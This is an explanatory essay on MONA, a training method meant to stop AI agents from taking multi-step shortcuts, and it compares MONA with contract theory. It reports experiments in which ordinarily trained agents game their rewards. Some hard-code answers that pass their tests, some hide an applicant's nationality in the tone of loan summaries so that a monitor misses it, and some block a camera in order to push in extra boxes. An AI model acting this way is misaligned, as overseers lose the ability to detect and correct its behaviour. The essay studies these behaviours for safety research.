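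Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times with the same rewards. The ordinary agents earned more recorded reward, but the MONA agents wrote better code, as measured by separate tests that neither group had seen. Farquhar and colleagues plotted the results as curves and did not give exact final scores.

In the invented example, MONA pushes the agent towards thorough tests only because the grader scores them slightly higher. Filan (2025) raised this point in an interview with David Lindner, who worked on MONA. If the grader scored only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would get the same reward, so the reward wouldn't push the agent towards either. Lindner replied that the grader probably scored thorough tests somewhat higher, although its instructions didn't mention thoroughness. The team never tried a reward for correctness alone. Lindner expected that the agent would then keep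 its existing tendency to write reasonable tests, but agreed that a reward for simplicity could push it towards trivial ones.

MONA therefore stops the agent from trading quality away, but it can't stop the agent from neglecting quality unless the approval rewards quality. It also doesn't stop cheating within a step. Some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which the length penalty was meant to discourage.

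### Nationality hidden in a summary

In another experiment, the model first had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan after reading only the summary. A monitoring model penalised any reference to nationality. Farquhar and colleagues invented the applications so that the decision marked as correct always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their finances only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that judged by finances alone could average $0.7-0.3=0.4$.

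Ordinary training produced agents that scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while the monitor's penalty stayed below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. These agents' summaries conveyed nationality through tone. For example, they described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably but expressed doubts about an English teacher with the same income and expenses. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their scores.

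Nothing rewarded the MONA agents for putting useful facts in the summary. They still included them because the applications were short and they could repeat almost everything. Lindner told Filan he would expect worse decisions if the applications were long and the summaries had to be short. The designer could then add approval for summaries that contain the relevant facts, to replace the incentive that the later reward no longer provides.

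### A blocked camera

The third setting is a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each move. The designer wants only one box in the hole, so a camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole.

Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the points that a well-behaved agent, which only ever pushes in one box, could expect from each position. Blocking the camera doesn't help such an agent, so blocking earns no extra approval. When training credited each move only with its immediate reward and approval, the trained agent pushed in one box. As they credited each move with rewards from more and more later moves, the agent eventually began to block the camera.

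They also added random errors to the approval. The agent then had to consider rewards a few moves ahead to do the task well, but it could still look ahead far enough to succeed without blocking the camera. Lindner, speaking from memory, told Filan that this worked for roughly 5 to 15 moves ahead.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) gives figures for a version with neural networks and adds his own experiment, in which the overseer is itself a trained program.

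| Training | One box, as intended | Camera blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.7% | 91.5% |
| MONA, exact approval | 99.9% | 0% |
| MONA, learned approval | 11.9% | 0% |

The top two rows come from results that Farquhar's team had released, so they aren't an independent replication. In the original experiment, one of three ordinary training runs never learned to block the camera. The team also used MONA to train a network that always blocked the camera, and the network stopped doing so. So MONA can remove a shortcut that an agent already uses, at least in this setting.

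For the last row, Heath trained one program to predict intended behaviour and another to predict camera blocking, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The agent never blocked the camera, but it also seldom completed the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original by Heath's count, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The result doesn't show whether learned approval would remain safe if the agent were trained enough to become competent.

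### What an overseer must notice in the booking service

Hart favoured separate contracts when the government can describe a good building in advance. MONA replaces that description with the overseer's approval, so the overseer has to recognise good design without seeing how much it later saves.

This seems realistic for the table of free rooms, since an experienced programmer could recognise the table's advantage from the code alone. MONA already removes the gain from dropping the ownership check, so the overseer needs to notice a missing check only to prevent neglect.

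In the earlier example, the reference model found the good design in 20% of its attempts and independently left out the check in 10%. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that training makes the agent always do what the overseer rewards and leaves its other behavior unchanged.

| What the overseer rewards | Good design | Check missing | Average total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the tests | 20% | 10% | 30 |
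| The ownership check | 20% | 0% | 100 |
| The good design | 100% | 10% | 430 |
| Both | 100% | 0% | 500 |
| A low expected server bill | 100% | 100% | −200 |

The best combined reward in the earlier example achieved 119. An overseer who adds nothing to the tests does worse, because the agent rarely finds the good design. To match the combined reward, the overseer only needs to be perceptive enough to raise the share of good designs from 20% to 38%, even if the check is still missing in 10% of attempts.

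Rewarding each stage only for its own work would discourage some productive investments. For example, an unusual way of storing bookings might look needlessly complicated in the code and save money only under heavy summer traffic. An overseer who doesn't understand the design will give it no credit. An overseer who waits for the summer's bills before approving it will also reward leaving out a check, because that can lower the bills too.

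### Approval that follows the server bill

An overseer who approves any action they expect to keep the bill low has the same effect as a combined reward (last row of the table). This can happen even if the overseer never sees a real bill, because the forecast bill also falls when the agent drops the check.

Filan's general point is that MONA fails if the overseer foresees that an action will bring a high reward later but doesn't see that the reward comes from something bad. It works if the overseer sees both, or if the overseer doesn't foresee the reward, since the action then earns no approval. Lindner considered this failure unlikely, because someone good enough to predict the result would usually notice how it came about.

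I think the combination is quite likely for cost-saving shortcuts. A program can forecast a server bill by counting database queries, without understanding why the service makes them. Predicting that a stranger will read a guest's travel dates is much harder. Farquhar's team gives a similar example in which the overseer of the loan decisions consults a prediction market. Traders who notice the hidden nationality will correctly predict a high score, but the overseer can't tell why from the price.

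Farquhar and colleagues rank the ways an overseer can decide whether to approve an agent's step by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to ask whether the step looks useful if the agent continues. The overseer can go further and rely on a stronger forecaster or a simulation. If the overseer waits to reward the real outcome, MONA becomes ordinary training again.

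One experiment in the loan setting used approval based on outcomes. A fixed copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the agent that wrote the summary received that decision's score as approval. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, even though training passed no reward back from its own later steps.

The safest question for the overseer to ask is how much the agent's plan would help a careful programmer who took over from there. In the booking service, the table of free rooms would still save that programmer 300 dollars a month, but leaving out the ownership checks would save nothing, because the programmer would put them back. The question is useful only while there is work left to take over, so the overseer has to ask it about plans and half-finished programs. In a finished program, the overseer has to look for the missing check directly.

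### When one agent builds and another runs the service

Suppose one agent writes the booking service and another, rewarded for a low server bill, runs it. The second agent can take shortcuts of its own, such as storing finished pages and sending the same copy to later visitors. This saves database queries, but it may show one guest's booking to another, and the ownership check can't prevent that if the program doesn't run again for the later visitor. Hart's model leaves this problem out because his operator only pays the running cost and has no choices that affect quality.

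Harm can also arise between the two stages. The writing agent may rely on the server to check who is making a request, while the running agent relies on the code to do it. Each then earns its full reward, and neither is responsible for the missing check. A related handover problem appeared in the experiment on the maintainability of agents' code, described earlier, where later tasks sometimes failed because of how the earlier code handled bad input.

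Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) explain in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* why a supervising agent may not notice such gaps. Each agent has information in its working memory that the others don't see, a model's internal workings are hard to read, and an agent's explanation may leave out part of its reasoning. This is a position paper, so it doesn't measure how often these problems occur.

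Economists often respond to hidden actions by paying for results. In an example from Rauba and colleagues, a mine owner can't see how hard a worker digs. A 100-dollar bonus for a large find makes hard work worthwhile for the worker and raises the owner's expected profit from 1,000 to about 1,433 dollars. This works because the bonus rewards finding gold, which is what the owner wants. But if the writing agent earned a bonus for the running agent's low bill, it would again have a reason to leave out the check.

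Whether an agent's reward depends on the later result matters more than how many agents do the work. The loan experiment with the fixed copy of the model provides some evidence for this, since rewarding the writer for the other model's score brought the shortcut back. Martimort and Pouyet also found this for a builder whose pay depends on the operator's costs.

Shared rewards also slow learning. If ten agents share one reward and their work varies equally and independently, the variance of the total is ten times that of one agent's work. Each agent needs about ten times as many attempts to detect the effect of a change in its own behaviour. Local rewards avoid this noise, but they leave out harm that arises between the stages.

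If the designer can test the running service for such harm, they can give each agent the full penalty for it. Each agent then has enough reason to prevent the harm even if the other does nothing. The designer can do this without sharing the savings on the server bill between them.

### When lost foresight costs more than the shortcut

AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to experts at first but proved brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that such a move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA, because an overseer wouldn't have seen its value in advance. Ordinary training is safer in Go than in most tasks, since winning is exactly what the designer wants.

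Filan doubts that this move is a good example, since Lee and the commentators took it seriously once they had seen it. He thinks some of the unusual openings Go programs discovered are better examples, because people understood them only after playing out several more moves. He suggested training a Go program using a good amateur's judgement as the approval signal, to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea. He expects approval to produce systems better than their overseers, because he can often recognise an excellent research proposal that he couldn't have written.

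The theory partly supports his view. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval correctly predicts how well an expert would do after each step, the resulting agent earns at least as much recorded reward as the expert. If the approval is instead based on the best possible behaviour, the agent earns as much recorded reward as it could through ordinary training.

Counting rewards from a few more steps doesn't always recover the foresight an agent loses when it counts only one. In one counterexample, the first path earns 1, then −10, then 100, and the second earns −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts one step chooses the first path, which has the higher total (91 against −91). An agent that counts two steps compares −9 with 9 and chooses the second path, which is worse overall.

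The worked case from Hart's model gives an idea of how good the overseer has to be. Suppose that the builder earns nothing for saved running cost, but an overseer credits him with a share $q$ of everything a better building brings, including its savings. He then invests $i=9q^2$ and ignores the shortcut, for a net gain of

$$18q-9q^2$$

Approval gives a net gain of 1.71 if the overseer recognises 10% of the value, and 6.75 if the overseer recognises half. It does better than the low weight on cost, which gave 3.56, when the overseer recognises more than about 22%. If the shortcut does three dollars of harm per dollar spent on it, the overseer has to recognise just over 25% for approval to beat bundling. Above about 42%, approval beats bundling for any shortcut that meets Hart's condition.

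With these figures, lost foresight costs more than the shortcut only when the overseer misses most of the value of good design and the shortcut does fairly little harm. When the harm is five dollars or more, bundling gains nothing over the basic prison, so even a poor overseer does better than bundling. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged that monitoring was preferable to MONA for the systems of the time, because the damage those systems could do was still small enough. They made an exception for harm that a designer can't tolerate even rarely and doesn't trust a monitor to catch.
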